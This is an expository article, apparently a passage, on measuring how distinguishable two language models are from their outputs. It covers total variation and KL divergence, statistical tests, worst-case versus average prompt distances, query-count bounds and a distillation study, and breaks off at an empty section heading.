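# Behavioral distance between AI models, measured by the inputs that best tell them apart

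## How two models are told apart from their outputs

The behavioral distance between two language models measures how accurately the best possible test could tell them apart by their answers, on the prompts where those answers differ most. It depends only on the models' outputs, so two models with different weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can be at distance zero, and the same weights can behave differently on two companies' servers. The measure is useful because few people run large models themselves. Most send prompts to an API, an interface to a model that a provider runs, and see little besides the answers.

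### From a prompt to a distribution over answers

A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) describes a generative model as a rule that assigns each input a probability distribution over outputs. Each answer is a random draw from the distribution for that prompt, so comparing two models on a prompt means comparing their distributions.

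The model builds each answer out of tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. The word "encoded", for example, might be split into "en", "code" and "d". Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. At every step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the text before it.

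Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the draw. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write the probability of token $i$ at temperature $T$, given logits $z$, as

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Near zero, the model picks the most likely token almost every time. A logprob is the natural logarithm of a token's probability at temperature 1. For example, a probability of 0.5 has a logprob of about −0.69, and a probability of 0.8 has a logprob of about −0.22. The logprobs of an answer's tokens add up to the logarithm of the whole answer's probability.

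In theory, a given prompt always produces the same logits, but on real servers they fluctuate. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that each token's logprob varied around an average. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the rest of the batch slightly affects the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different chips. Providers also deliberately take shortcuts such as quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* that, for these reasons, two systems serving the same model can produce meaningfully different distributions. A tester is therefore always comparing models together with the hardware and software that serve them.

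### The guessing game

Suppose a fair coin flip, hidden from the tester, picks model A or model B. The chosen model answers one prompt, once. The tester sees the answer, knows both models' full output distributions, and must name the model. The question is how much better the tester can do than blind guessing, which is right half the time.

Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, use this game as a protocol for buying data. A buyer who wants evidence that a seller's dataset differs from a reference distribution secretly draws an item from one of the two and asks the seller to name the source. If the two differ little, no strategy lets the seller do much better than chance.

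The answer to the question is a quantity called total variation distance, or TV. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, where an event is any set $S$ of possible answers:

$$\mathrm{TV}(A,B) = \max_S\,[B(S)-A(S)] = \tfrac12\sum_y |A(y)-B(y)|.$$

It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common.

The link to accuracy takes only a few lines. Any fixed way of guessing amounts to choosing a set $S$ of answers on which the tester names B, and naming A on all the others. When the coin has picked B, the tester is right with probability $B(S)$. When it has picked A, the tester is right with probability $1-A(S)$. Each case comes up half the time, so

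$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 B(S) + \tfrac12\,(1-A(S)) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,[B(S)-A(S)].$$

By definition, the bracket cannot exceed TV. It equals TV when $S$ contains exactly the answers to which B gives more probability than A does, so the best strategy is to name whichever model was more likely to give the observed answer. Randomizing does not help, because a randomized strategy's accuracy is an average of the accuracies of fixed strategies, and so cannot exceed the highest of them. The best possible accuracy is therefore $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$.

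Suppose a prompt asks for the result of a coin toss. Model A answers "heads" 50% of the time and model B 80% of the time; otherwise, both answer "tails". The probabilities differ by 0.3 for each answer, so TV, half the sum of these differences, is 0.3. The tester names B on "heads" and A on "tails", which is right for 80% of B's answers and 50% of A's, or 65% overall. The distinguishing advantage, accuracy minus the 1/2 expected from random guessing, is 0.15, or half of TV.

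The 35% error rate is the average of two rates, since the tester mistakes A for B 50% of the time and B for A 20% of the time. These rates add up to 0.7, which is 1 − TV. Canonne and colleagues restate a standard lemma that a tester who sees a single answer can trade one kind of error for the other but can't bring the sum below 1 − TV.

Accuracy improves with more answers. If the chosen model answers the coin prompt ten times, the best strategy is to name B when seven or more answers are "heads". The TV between the two models' distributions over batches of ten answers is about 0.71, which raises accuracy to 85%.

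The TV between two models depends on the settings and the prompt. Halving the temperature to 0.5 makes B answer "heads" 94% of the time while A stays at 50%, so the TV for one answer rises from 0.3 to 0.44 even though neither model's weights have changed. A and B might also give identical answers to an arithmetic question, which is why the behavioral distance takes the maximum over prompts.

Total variation distance (TV) can also be interpreted without a game. Price and colleagues point out that if the TV between two distributions is 0.01, their draws can be paired so that they are identical 99% of the time. This interpretation may be more helpful to a customer wondering whether a small difference matters.

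### Total variation and KL divergence

Machine-learning researchers more often report a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B) = \sum_y A(y)\,\log\frac{A(y)}{B(y)}.$$

The KL divergence from A to B is the average, over answers drawn from A, of the logarithm of A's probability of giving that answer divided by B's. Unlike TV, it depends on the order of the two models. In the coin example, it is 0.223 from A to B and 0.193 from B to A.

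KL divergence is popular for two reasons. The usual training objective for language models is a kind of KL divergence, and KL obeys a chain rule. Under this rule, the divergence between two distributions over long answers is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, which anyone with access to the token probabilities can compute step by step. Total variation distance (TV) has no such rule, and estimating it for long answers takes special algorithms.

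Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

$$\mathrm{TV}(A,B) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B)}.$$

For the coin, the right-hand side is 0.33 and the true TV is 0.3. A small KL therefore guarantees a small TV, but KL can be large even when TV is small. If A produces a certain word once in a million answers and B never does, the TV between them is one in a million, and no tester will notice the difference in a reasonable time. The KL from A to B is nevertheless infinite, because the formula divides by the probability B gives that word, which is zero.

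This happens with real services. Many APIs sample only from the $k$ most probable tokens at each step, and if one provider sets $k$ to 20 and another to 30, the second can produce tokens that the first never will. A filter on swear words has the same effect. Price and colleagues give this as a main reason to prefer TV, since such tokens add no more to TV than their probability. Another reason is practical. No finite number of samples can establish that a model never produces a rare token, so samples alone cannot in general be used to estimate KL to a given precision.

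TV also has a weakness, which is that it cannot exceed 1. When the coin experiment is lengthened from one toss to ten and then to a hundred, TV rises from 0.3 to 0.71 to above 0.99, while KL rises from 0.22 to 2.2 to 22. Pinsker's inequality doesn't help once KL passes 2, because its upper bound on TV is then above 1. If two pairs of models are both easy to tell apart, TV will hardly show which pair is further apart, but KL may. TV is the better choice for determining whether a tester could notice a difference at all, because it measures that directly.

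### Testing with samples alone

Unlike the tester in the guessing game, a real customer doesn't know either model's distribution of answers. The distributions can't be estimated in full from samples, because there are more than $10^{255}$ possible strings of 50 Llama 3 tokens, and two modest batches of long answers may not share a single one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore treats the comparison as a two-sample test. The tester collects one batch of answers from an endpoint, which is an address where one provider serves one named model, and a second batch from a reference model. The reference is either the model the endpoint is supposed to match or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

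The null hypothesis is that both batches come from the same distribution. The tester computes a statistic that tends to be larger the more the batches differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. A permutation test estimates this probability by pooling the two batches, then repeatedly shuffling the answers, splitting them into two groups and recomputing the statistic. Under the null hypothesis, the original split is as arbitrary as any of the shuffled ones, so the share of shuffles that match or exceed the original statistic serves as the p-value.

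If A and B each answer the coin prompt ten times, and A gives five "heads" and B eight, the difference is three. Shuffling the twenty answers between the models gives a difference of three or more about 35% of the time, so the p-value is 0.35 and a tester who wants it below 0.05 has no grounds to report a difference. With a hundred answers from each model and the same proportions, the difference is 30. Fewer than one shuffle in ten thousand gives a difference that large, so the tester can reject the null hypothesis.

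The test with batches of ten missed a real difference between the models. A test's power is how often it detects a difference when there is one. It depends on the size of the difference, the number of answers and the choice of statistic. "No significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that two models are the same unless the tester also states the test's power to detect the change that matters.

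The false-positive rate is how often the test reports a difference when there is none. The tester sets this rate by choosing a p-value threshold, and a threshold of 0.05 gives a rate of about 5%. Even a low rate produces many false alarms when there are many tests. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour, or 4,536 checks a day. At a 5% false-positive rate, they would have had about 227 false alarms a day even if no endpoint had changed.

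Lowering the threshold for an alarm raises both power and the false-positive rate, so researchers often summarize a detector's performance over all thresholds with a score called ROC AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a real difference gets a higher statistic than a randomly chosen case without one, counting ties as half. The score is 0.5 for a detector that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Because it includes thresholds with false-positive rates that nobody would accept in practice, a detector with a good score may still perform poorly at the threshold a tester needs.

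TV limits this score too. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the ROC AUC of the best possible detector as $\tfrac12 + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2$, which is best read as an upper limit. For the coin prompt, the formula gives 0.755, but the best detector scores only 0.65 because many comparisons end in ties when there are only two possible answers.

### What the tester can see

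With black-box access, the tester sees only output text. Grey-box access adds logprobs, and white-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that each level includes the one before it. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access.

Researchers use "grey-box" differently enough to cause confusion. Dobriban counts access as grey-box when the API returns the probability of its output, which is close to the sense used here. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also counts access to some internal activations as grey-box, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the word for an investigator who has server logs and system prompts but no weights. Chauvin and colleagues call their method black-box although it uses logprobs. Comparing two studies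 therefore requires checking what the testers had access to.

A single logprob gives a probability that would otherwise take many repeated answers to estimate, but logprobs are often unavailable. Chauvin and colleagues got responses from 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' APIs, and 164 of them (23%) returned logprobs when requested. Those endpoints gave logprobs for only the top 5 to 20 tokens at each step. Some newer models offer less. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer posted the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", which are models that work through intermediate steps before they answer, though GPT-5.1 still returned some.

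Providers are also removing control over temperature. GPT-5 accepts only the default value of 1, according to an error message in another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude 5 Sonnet ignore the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Testers of these models cannot reduce the randomness to get steadier answers, so they have to collect more answers instead.

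Whatever their access, testers mostly want to know which model an endpoint serves, whether it has changed since they last checked, and how its answers differ from those of the model they expected.

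## Defining the distance by the most distinguishing prompt

A tester who is free to choose the prompt will pick the one on which the two models' answers differ most. The worst-prompt distance between two models is the total variation distance (TV) on that prompt. If $A_x$ is the distribution of model A's answers to prompt $x$, and $X$ is the set of prompts the tester may send, then

$$d(A,B)=\sup_{x\in X}\mathrm{TV}(A_x,B_x).$$

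The supremum, written "sup", is the smallest number that none of the TVs exceeds. Every real model has a maximum prompt length, so $X$ is finite and the supremum is the largest TV. A tester who sends the prompt with the largest TV and knows how both models answer it names the right model with probability $(1+d)/2$ after one answer.

The distance obeys the triangle inequality. For any three models and any prompt $x$,

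$$\mathrm{TV}(A_x,C_x)\le \mathrm{TV}(A_x,B_x)+\mathrm{TV}(B_x,C_x)\le d(A,B)+d(B,C).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $x$, so it also bounds the largest value of the left-hand side, which is $d(A,C)$. Testers can therefore chain comparisons. If a model is within 0.02 of its predecessor, and the predecessor is within 0.03 of an audited version, then the new model is within 0.05 of the audited version.

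The distance is zero exactly when the two models have the same distribution of answers to every prompt in $X$. Their weights may still differ. For instance, reordering the neurons inside a layer changes the list of weights but not the outputs. The models may also differ on prompts outside $X$. Two models that differ only on French prompts are at distance zero if $X$ contains only English prompts.

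### Averaging over prompts instead

The average-prompt distance replaces the maximum with an average over a stated distribution $P$ of prompts:

$$\bar d_P(A,B)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\mathrm{TV}(A_x,B_x).$$

It corresponds to a version of the guessing game in which both the prompt and the model are chosen at random. The tester sees the prompt and the answer, and the best possible accuracy is $(1+\bar d_P)/2$.

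The two distances can differ greatly. Suppose two models behave identically except on one prompt in a million, where their answers have nothing in common. The worst-prompt distance is 1, and the average-prompt distance, with all million prompts equally likely, is 0.000001. A tester who knows that prompt can tell which model answered every time, while one who gets a single random prompt is right 50.00005% of the time and would have to send about three million random prompts for a 95% chance of hitting the one that differs.

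A second pair of models might differ slightly on every prompt, with a TV of 0.01 each time. This pair is ten thousand times further apart than the first when measured by the average TV, but a hundred times closer when measured by the TV on the worst prompt. The average is more useful to a customer who sends ordinary prompts and wants to know how often the answers will change. The worst prompt matters more when somebody might seek out the difference, or when a single bad answer is serious. If the special prompt contains a trigger, a phrase that switches on behavior the model doesn't otherwise show, anyone who knows the phrase can produce that behavior at will.

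An average distance is much easier to measure, because it doesn't require a search for the most distinguishing prompt. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) uses an average to compare 32 models from six families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral). Each model gave one answer to each of the same 10,000 prompts, taken from 13 public benchmarks. An embedding model then converted each answer into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings got similar lists. The distance between two models is the straight-line distance between their lists for the same prompt, averaged over all the prompts.

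For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbor belonged to the same family. GPT-2, from 2019, was by far the most isolated, at an average distance of 88.5 from the others. The closest pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, were 6.8 apart. Newer models tended to be closer to models from other families (the correlation between release date and distance to other families was −0.52). Three other embedding models ranked the pairs in much the same order, so these patterns do not depend on the choice of embedding.

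This distance differs from TV in several ways. It mostly ignores rewording, while TV counts any difference in text. Two different models are at distance zero if their converted answers match on all 10,000 prompts. Two sets of answers from the same model would usually be some distance apart, because each prompt gets only one random answer. A bank of 10,000 random prompts would have only a 1% chance of containing the special prompt in the one-in-a-million example. Even if it did, that prompt's weight in the average would be only one ten-thousandth.

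Qiao and colleagues also prove a theorem about the average-prompt TV itself, which helps to explain why two companies' models might behave alike. Let $\eta$ be the average TV between the two distributions of answers that the models were trained to imitate. Then

$$\bar d_P(A,B)\le \eta+\sqrt{\tfrac12\kappa_A\varepsilon_A}+\sqrt{\tfrac12\kappa_B\varepsilon_B}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_A$ is the average KL divergence, over training prompts, from the distribution model A was meant to learn (its target) to the one it learned. $\kappa_A$ is the largest factor by which any prompt is overrepresented in the comparison relative to A's training. The proof uses the triangle inequality to bound the distance between A and B by the sum of three distances: from A to its target, from A's target to B's target, and from B's target to B. It then applies Pinsker's inequality to the first and last.

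Because of the factor $\kappa$, the theorem guarantees little about the worst prompt. If $\varepsilon_A$ is 0.01 and the comparison uses the same mix of prompts as training, $\kappa_A$ is 1 and A's learning error adds only 0.07 to the bound. If the comparison uses a single prompt that made up one millionth of the training prompts, $\kappa_A$ is a million and the same term is about 71, which makes the bound useless because TV never exceeds 1. Two well-trained models can be close on average and still give completely different answers to rare prompts.

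### Sending more than one prompt

A tester can usually send several prompts and choose each one after reading the earlier answers. Maurer (2002), in *Indistinguishability of Random Systems*, defines a distance for this situation, originally to prove the security of ciphers. A "random system" in this sense takes inputs one at a time and produces each output with probabilities that may depend on everything that came before. A tester $D$ sends $q$ inputs and then names A or B. The $q$-query distance is

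$$d_q(A,B)=\max_D\,\bigl|\Pr[D\text{ names B}\mid\text{B answers}]-\Pr[D\text{ names B}\mid\text{A answers}]\bigr|.$$

The best possible accuracy is $(1+d_q)/2$, as before, and the triangle inequality still holds. With one query, $d_1$ is the worst-prompt distance $d$.

How fast $d_q$ grows depends on whether the endpoint has memory. An endpoint is memoryless if its answer to a request depends only on the contents of that request. A chatbot can be memoryless even though it appears to remember earlier messages, because chat software can resend the whole conversation as a single prompt with every new message.

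For memoryless endpoints, $d_q$ is at most $q$ times $d$. To see why, imagine running the same tester against A and against B side by side. The first prompt is the same in both runs. Its TV is at most $d$, so there is a way of pairing the two models' random draws that makes the answers identical with probability at least $1-d$. When they are identical, the tester has seen the same thing in both runs and sends the same second prompt. The argument repeats, and all $q$ answers match with probability at least $(1-d)^q$. If they all match, the tester reaches the same verdict in both runs. Therefore

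$$d_q\le 1-(1-d)^q\le qd.$$

For example, if the worst-prompt distance is 0.001, a hundred queries give a distance of at most 0.1 and an accuracy of at most 55%, however the tester chooses the prompts.

The bound fails for endpoints with a memory. Suppose a prompt asks for a coin toss. One endpoint tosses a fair coin for every request, and the other tosses it once, stores the answer and returns it to everyone who sends the same prompt. A single answer is equally likely to be heads or tails from either endpoint, so $d_1$ is 0. Two answers always match on the second endpoint but match only half the time on the first, so $d_2$ is 0.5. A tester who repeats prompts therefore needs to know whether the provider caches answers.

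There is also a bound in the other direction. If memoryless models A and B differ on any allowed prompt, with a TV of $\delta$, there is a set $S$ of answers to which B gives $\delta$ more probability than A does. The tester can send that prompt $q$ times and name B if the share of answers in $S$ is above the midpoint between the two models' probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, puts the chance of a mistake at no more than $e^{-q\delta^2/2}$ for either model. It follows that

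$$d_q\ge 1-2e^{-q\delta^2/2}.$$

As $q$ grows, the right-hand side approaches 1, no matter how small $\delta$ is.

With unlimited queries, the distance between two memoryless models is 0 if they agree on every allowed prompt and 1 if they differ on any of them. That makes it almost useless for real endpoints, where a different chip can shift the probabilities slightly. A useful distance has to specify a query budget, a set of allowed prompts and the testers it covers.

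The choice of allowed prompts matters because some differences between models are obvious but unimportant. If the tester may ask which company made the model, two models that agree on everything else can be at distance 1. Answer length also needs a limit. If the two models in the earlier coin example can produce independent tosses within one answer, one query that asks for a hundred tosses gives the tester as much information as a hundred queries that each ask for one.

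### What a good prompt is worth

The number of answers a tester needs depends heavily on the prompt. Suppose one model says "yes" to a prompt 50% of the time and the other says it 60% of the time. A tester who knows both rates needs about 270 answers to name the right model with 95% accuracy. On another prompt, the first model says "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, while the second always says "yes". The tester names the first model if any answer is "no" and the second otherwise. This is wrong only when the first model says "yes" every time, which has a 1 in 16 chance of happening over four answers. Each model is equally likely to be the one tested, so the overall error rate is 1 in 32, and four answers give about 97% accuracy. Three would give just under 94%.

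The second prompt's higher TV, 0.5 against 0.1, is only part of the explanation. The other part is that an answer one model never gives identifies the other model as soon as it appears. The table shows how many answers a tester needs for 95% accuracy with and without this advantage, at three values of TV.

| TV on the prompt | Both models give both answers | Answers needed | One model never gives one of the answers | Answers needed |
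|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% against 51% | about 27,000 | 0% against 1% | 230 |
| 0.1 | 50% against 60% | about 270 | 0% against 10% | 22 |
| 0.5 | 25% against 75% | 9 | 0% against 50% | 4 |

Making the TV ten times smaller makes the test a hundred times longer when both models give both answers at rates near a half, but only about ten times longer when one model never gives one of the answers. In the second case, the tester reaches the upper bound of $1-(1-d)^q$ exactly.

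Two prompts with the same TV can therefore differ in value by a factor of more than a hundred. The best prompt for one query is also not always the best for many. If the tester gets only one answer, a prompt on which the two models have rates of 50% and 60% is better than one with rates of 0% and 9%, but with 50 answers the second prompt is far better. Looking for a better prompt is worthwhile only if the search takes fewer queries than the prompt saves.

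### Limits on the tester

Edward Moore's 1956 paper *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* studies how to tell apart deterministic machines with a finite number of internal states when an experimenter can choose the inputs and read the outputs but cannot open the machine. Moore called two states indistinguishable if no experiment gives different outputs from them. He proved that if two states of a machine with $n$ states are distinguishable, some sequence of at most $n-1$ inputs tells them apart. Without a limit on the number of states, however, no finite experiment can identify a machine, because a larger machine could always produce the same outputs during the experiment and different ones later.

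Moore's question has a yes-or-no answer, like the distance with an unlimited budget. Cryptographers needed a finer distinction because real attackers have limited time. *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) proposed a kind of encryption that reveals nothing about the message to an adversary who knows the encryption algorithm and sees the encrypted text. No public-key system can achieve this against unlimited computing power, so the guarantee has to be limited to adversaries who can do only a feasible amount of computation. Maurer credits Blum and Micali with introducing the idea of two indistinguishable systems, which they used to define generators of apparently random bits.

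In *How to Construct Random Functions*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali construct functions that turn one $k$-bit number into another, each determined by a secret $k$-bit key. The tester chooses the inputs and sees the function's outputs, as someone prompting a model does. If functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse exist, no efficient algorithm can tell such a function from a truly random one in this way.

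A tester with unlimited computing power would succeed after only two queries. Two $k$-bit outputs can form $2^{2k}$ possible pairs, but the $2^k$ keys can produce at most $2^k$ of them. The tester tries every key and checks whether any gives the observed pair. A truly random function passes this check with probability at most $2^{-k}$, which for a 128-bit key is less than one in $10^{38}$. The two-query distance is therefore almost exactly 1 for an unlimited tester and almost 0 for an efficient one, so the distance depends on the tester's computing power as well as the number of queries.

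Lecture slides titled *Indistinguishability and Semantic Security* (2009) give the standard way of stating all the limits together. A family of functions is $(t,q,\varepsilon)$-pseudorandom if no adversary who runs for time $t$ and makes at most $q$ queries has an advantage above $\varepsilon$ in telling it from random functions. Advantage here is the difference between two probabilities, as in $d_q$, and ranges from 0 to 1. The distinguishing advantage used elsewhere in this comparison of models is accuracy minus 1/2, which is half as large, so published figures can be compared directly only if they use the same definition.

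### Bounded indistinguishability for language models

*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) applies this kind of definition to language models. Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the answers of a larger one, the teacher. In Hasan's game, a hidden coin flip decides whether the teacher or the student answers. The adversary sends up to $q$ prompts, which may depend on earlier answers, and then guesses which model answered. The student is $(\varepsilon,q,t,\mathbb{A})$-indistinguishable from the teacher if no adversary in the class $\mathbb{A}$, using up to $q$ queries and at most $t$ computation, has a distinguishing advantage above $\varepsilon$.

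The definition also depends on a distribution of prompts, but it doesn't specify how the adversary's prompts come from it. They are "drawn from, or selected with respect to" this distribution. Drawing them at random gives an average-type distance, while letting the adversary select any prompt the distribution can produce gives a worst-prompt distance. The two readings give nearly opposite answers for the one-in-a-million pair. Hasan's experiments use a fixed set of held-out prompts, so they measure the average type.

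The prompts came from a suite of 5,000 built from templates, in ten categories such as reasoning, coding, formatting and safety. Hasan used 4,000 for training and kept 1,000 for testing. The teachers were versions of Qwen and Llama with 3 billion weights, and the students were models from the same families with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights. The training method, LoRA, leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

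Training made the students' answers more similar to the teachers'. Hasan measured similarity by comparing the answers' embeddings, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. It rose from 0.788 to 0.862 for the Qwen student and from 0.814 to 0.874 for the Llama student. These scores don't measure whether student and teacher can still be told apart, so Hasan also trained classifiers, built on the small language models DistilBERT and RoBERTa, to decide which model wrote an answer, given the prompt and the answer.

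On Qwen, the DistilBERT classifier was right 77.8% of the time before distillation and 59.8% afterwards, so its advantage fell from 0.278 to 0.098. The RoBERTa classifier averaged only 58.4% on the same task before distillation, and its accuracy varied widely between training runs. Both classifiers were distinguishing the same models, so the gap between 77.8% and 58.4% comes entirely from the classifiers.

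For this reason, a classifier's result is only a lower limit on the distance. An advantage of 0.278 implies an average-prompt TV of at least 0.556, apart from sampling error, and a better tester might find a larger one. After distillation, RoBERTa was right 49.9% of the time on Llama, which is no better than guessing, while DistilBERT was right 54.5% of the time. The true TV is probably much higher than either result suggests, because Hasan generated the teachers' answers at low temperature, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. If the two models' usual answers to a prompt differ by even one word, a tester who knew both answers would almost always be right.

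Hasan also tried a Llama model as a judge, giving it a Qwen teacher's answer and a student's answer to the same prompt and asking it to pick the teacher's. Because language models often favor the text in one position, Hasan presented each pair in both orders and counted only the pairs for which the judge picked the same answer both times. On those pairs, its advantage was 0.158 before distillation and 0.081 afterwards.

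Leaving out the inconsistent verdicts makes the judge look better than it was. It was consistent on 64.4% of pairs before distillation and 53.4% afterwards, while random guessing would be consistent on about half. If the inconsistent pairs count as coin flips, the advantage falls from about 0.10 to 0.04. The direction of the result is the same, but at 0.04 the judge can barely tell which answer is the teacher's. Comparing two answers side by side is also a different task from naming the source of a single answer, so the judge's figures are not directly comparable with the classifiers'.

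After distillation, the judge detected the remaining differences best on prompts about style and formatting, prompts with typos or paraphrases, and technical and coding questions. It performed closer to chance on summaries, general questions and safety prompts. An average over all ten categories does not show this variation, and the worst-prompt distance could be larger than even the figure for the worst category.

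Hasan tested whether the Qwen student learned better from prompts on which the models disagreed, and found no advantage over random choice. One version of the student learned from randomly chosen prompts, with each category represented in proportion. Others learned from prompts on which the teacher and an early student had disagreed most. With 2,000 prompts, random selection gave a similarity of 0.853 and the two disagreement-based methods gave 0.851 and 0.852. With 4,000 prompts, the size of the whole training set, the scores still ranged from 0.860 to 0.863, so gaps this small are probably noise. The experiment does not settle whether disagreement is a good guide for a tester, who needs only one prompt that separates the models rather than broad coverage.

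For purposes where wording doesn't matter, Hasan defines a second game in which the adversary sees only a label for each answer, such as whether the model refused. Replacing answers with labels cannot increase TV, so two models may be easy to tell apart by their text and impossible to tell apart by what they refuse. The reverse happened in the distillation experiment, where the Qwen student trained on 4,000 randomly chosen prompts gave answers that closely resembled its teacher's, but the two differed on whether to answer about one test prompt in eight. Increasing the number of training prompts from 500 to 4,000 raised their similarity from 0.834 to 0.863, but the share of test prompts on which both refused or both complied rose only from 86.1% to 87.6%.

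## Estimating the distance on a given prompt

Counting how often each answer appears is enough to estimate the total variation distance (TV) on a coin-toss prompt, but not on prompts with long answers, which almost never repeat. Suppose a model has a million equally likely answers to a prompt. Two batches of 1,000 answers from this model will have about one answer in common, so the TV estimated from their frequencies will be about 0.999, when the true value is 0.

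Collecting more answers doesn't solve the problem. Even measuring how far a distribution over $N$ outcomes is from uniform takes on the order of $N/\log N$ samples or more, according to a result that *Optimal mass estimation in the conditional sampling model* (2025) cites. If 20 tokens can come next at each of 500 steps, $N$ is more than $10^{650}$. Two-sample tests need far fewer answers to detect that two models differ, but they don't measure the TV.

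Price and colleagues avoid this problem by working one token at a time. A tester can send the prompt together with the beginning of an answer and look at which token comes next. Doing this at every position gives the probability of the whole answer, even if the model would never produce that answer twice.

### Averaging a score over answers

Let $P$ and $Q$ be the two models' distributions of answers to the prompt. Let $M$ be their equal mixture, in which a fair coin decides which model supplies the answer. Then

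$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim M}\left[\frac{|P(x)-Q(x)|}{P(x)+Q(x)}\right].$$

This follows from writing the expectation as a sum over answers $x$. Each answer has probability $\tfrac12(P(x)+Q(x))$ under the mixture, which cancels the denominator and leaves $\tfrac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|$, the definition of TV.

The fraction gives each answer a score. The score is 0 if both models are equally likely to give the answer and 1 if only one of them ever gives it. Suppose a prompt asks for a color and the models choose among three:

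| Answer | Model A | Model B | Mixture | Score | Mixture × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 1/3 | 0.15 |
| green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| blue | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |

The last column adds up to 0.3, which is the TV. The scores also show how much each answer helps in the guessing game. A tester who sees "blue" knows it came from B, one who sees "green" can only guess, and one who sees "red" should name A and will be right two times in three.

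A tester can therefore draw answers from the mixture, score each one and average the scores. Because every score is between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that about 600 answers give an error of at most 0.05 with 90% probability. That number doesn't depend on how many answers are possible. The tester still has to find $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ for the answers drawn.

### The cost in queries

The number of queries needed depends on four quantities. The length of the answer in tokens is $n$, $\varepsilon$ is the error in TV that the tester will accept, and $K$ is the largest number of tokens that can come next at any step. If the endpoint returns probabilities, $\sigma$ is their typical relative error, so $\sigma=0.019$ means they are usually off by about 1.9%. More exactly, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the returned probability divided by the true one, averaged over tokens drawn from the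 true distribution. Each query sends a prefix (the prompt plus the first part of an answer) and gets back either one random next token or the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

With exact probabilities, each answer takes $n$ queries to each model, one for each token. The number of answers needed is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the total number of queries is proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. Price and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in general. Their proof uses pairs of models that differ only at the last token of hidden paths, which the tester has to trace almost token by token.

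With samples alone, the tester must estimate each token's probability from how often it appears in repeated draws. Errors accumulate when the tester multiplies $n$ estimates, so each position needs roughly $nK$ draws, and the total rises to about $n^2K/\varepsilon^2$. With noisy probabilities, the total falls between these two cases. The table gives the totals for answers of 500 tokens, with $K=20$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\sigma=0.019$. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so the numbers are useful mainly for comparison.

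| What a query returns | Queries needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled token | $n^2K/\varepsilon^2$ | 2,000,000,000 |
| Exact probabilities | $n/\varepsilon^2$ | 200,000 |
| Noisy probabilities | $(n+n^2\sigma^2)/\varepsilon^2$ | 236,000 |

A single sampled token can be treated as a very noisy reading of the probabilities, with 1 for the token drawn and 0 for all the others. Its $\sigma^2$ is at most $K-1$, and substituting that value into the last formula gives roughly the first. The best proven lower bound for samples alone grows only in proportion to $n$, so it isn't known whether the $n^2$ is necessary in that case.

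In experiments, too, estimating the distance from samples takes far more queries than estimating it from exact probabilities. On an artificial pair of models with a known TV, reaching a typical error of 0.05 took about 600 times as many. Real answers are hard to handle with samples because they usually contain some unlikely tokens. In the median 500-token answer from the engines that Price and colleagues studied, the least likely token had a probability of about 0.0008, so a tester would need more than a thousand draws at that position to expect to see it once. A simple sampling estimator with 250,000 draws per answer recovered less than a third of the true distance.

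Testers without access to logprobs need far fewer queries if they ask for short answers. For a one-token "yes" or "no", $n$ is 1 and $K$ is 2, and the first formula gives 800 queries. The result then applies only to that short answer, and two models that agree on "yes" might explain it in different words.

### Why the same request gives different probabilities

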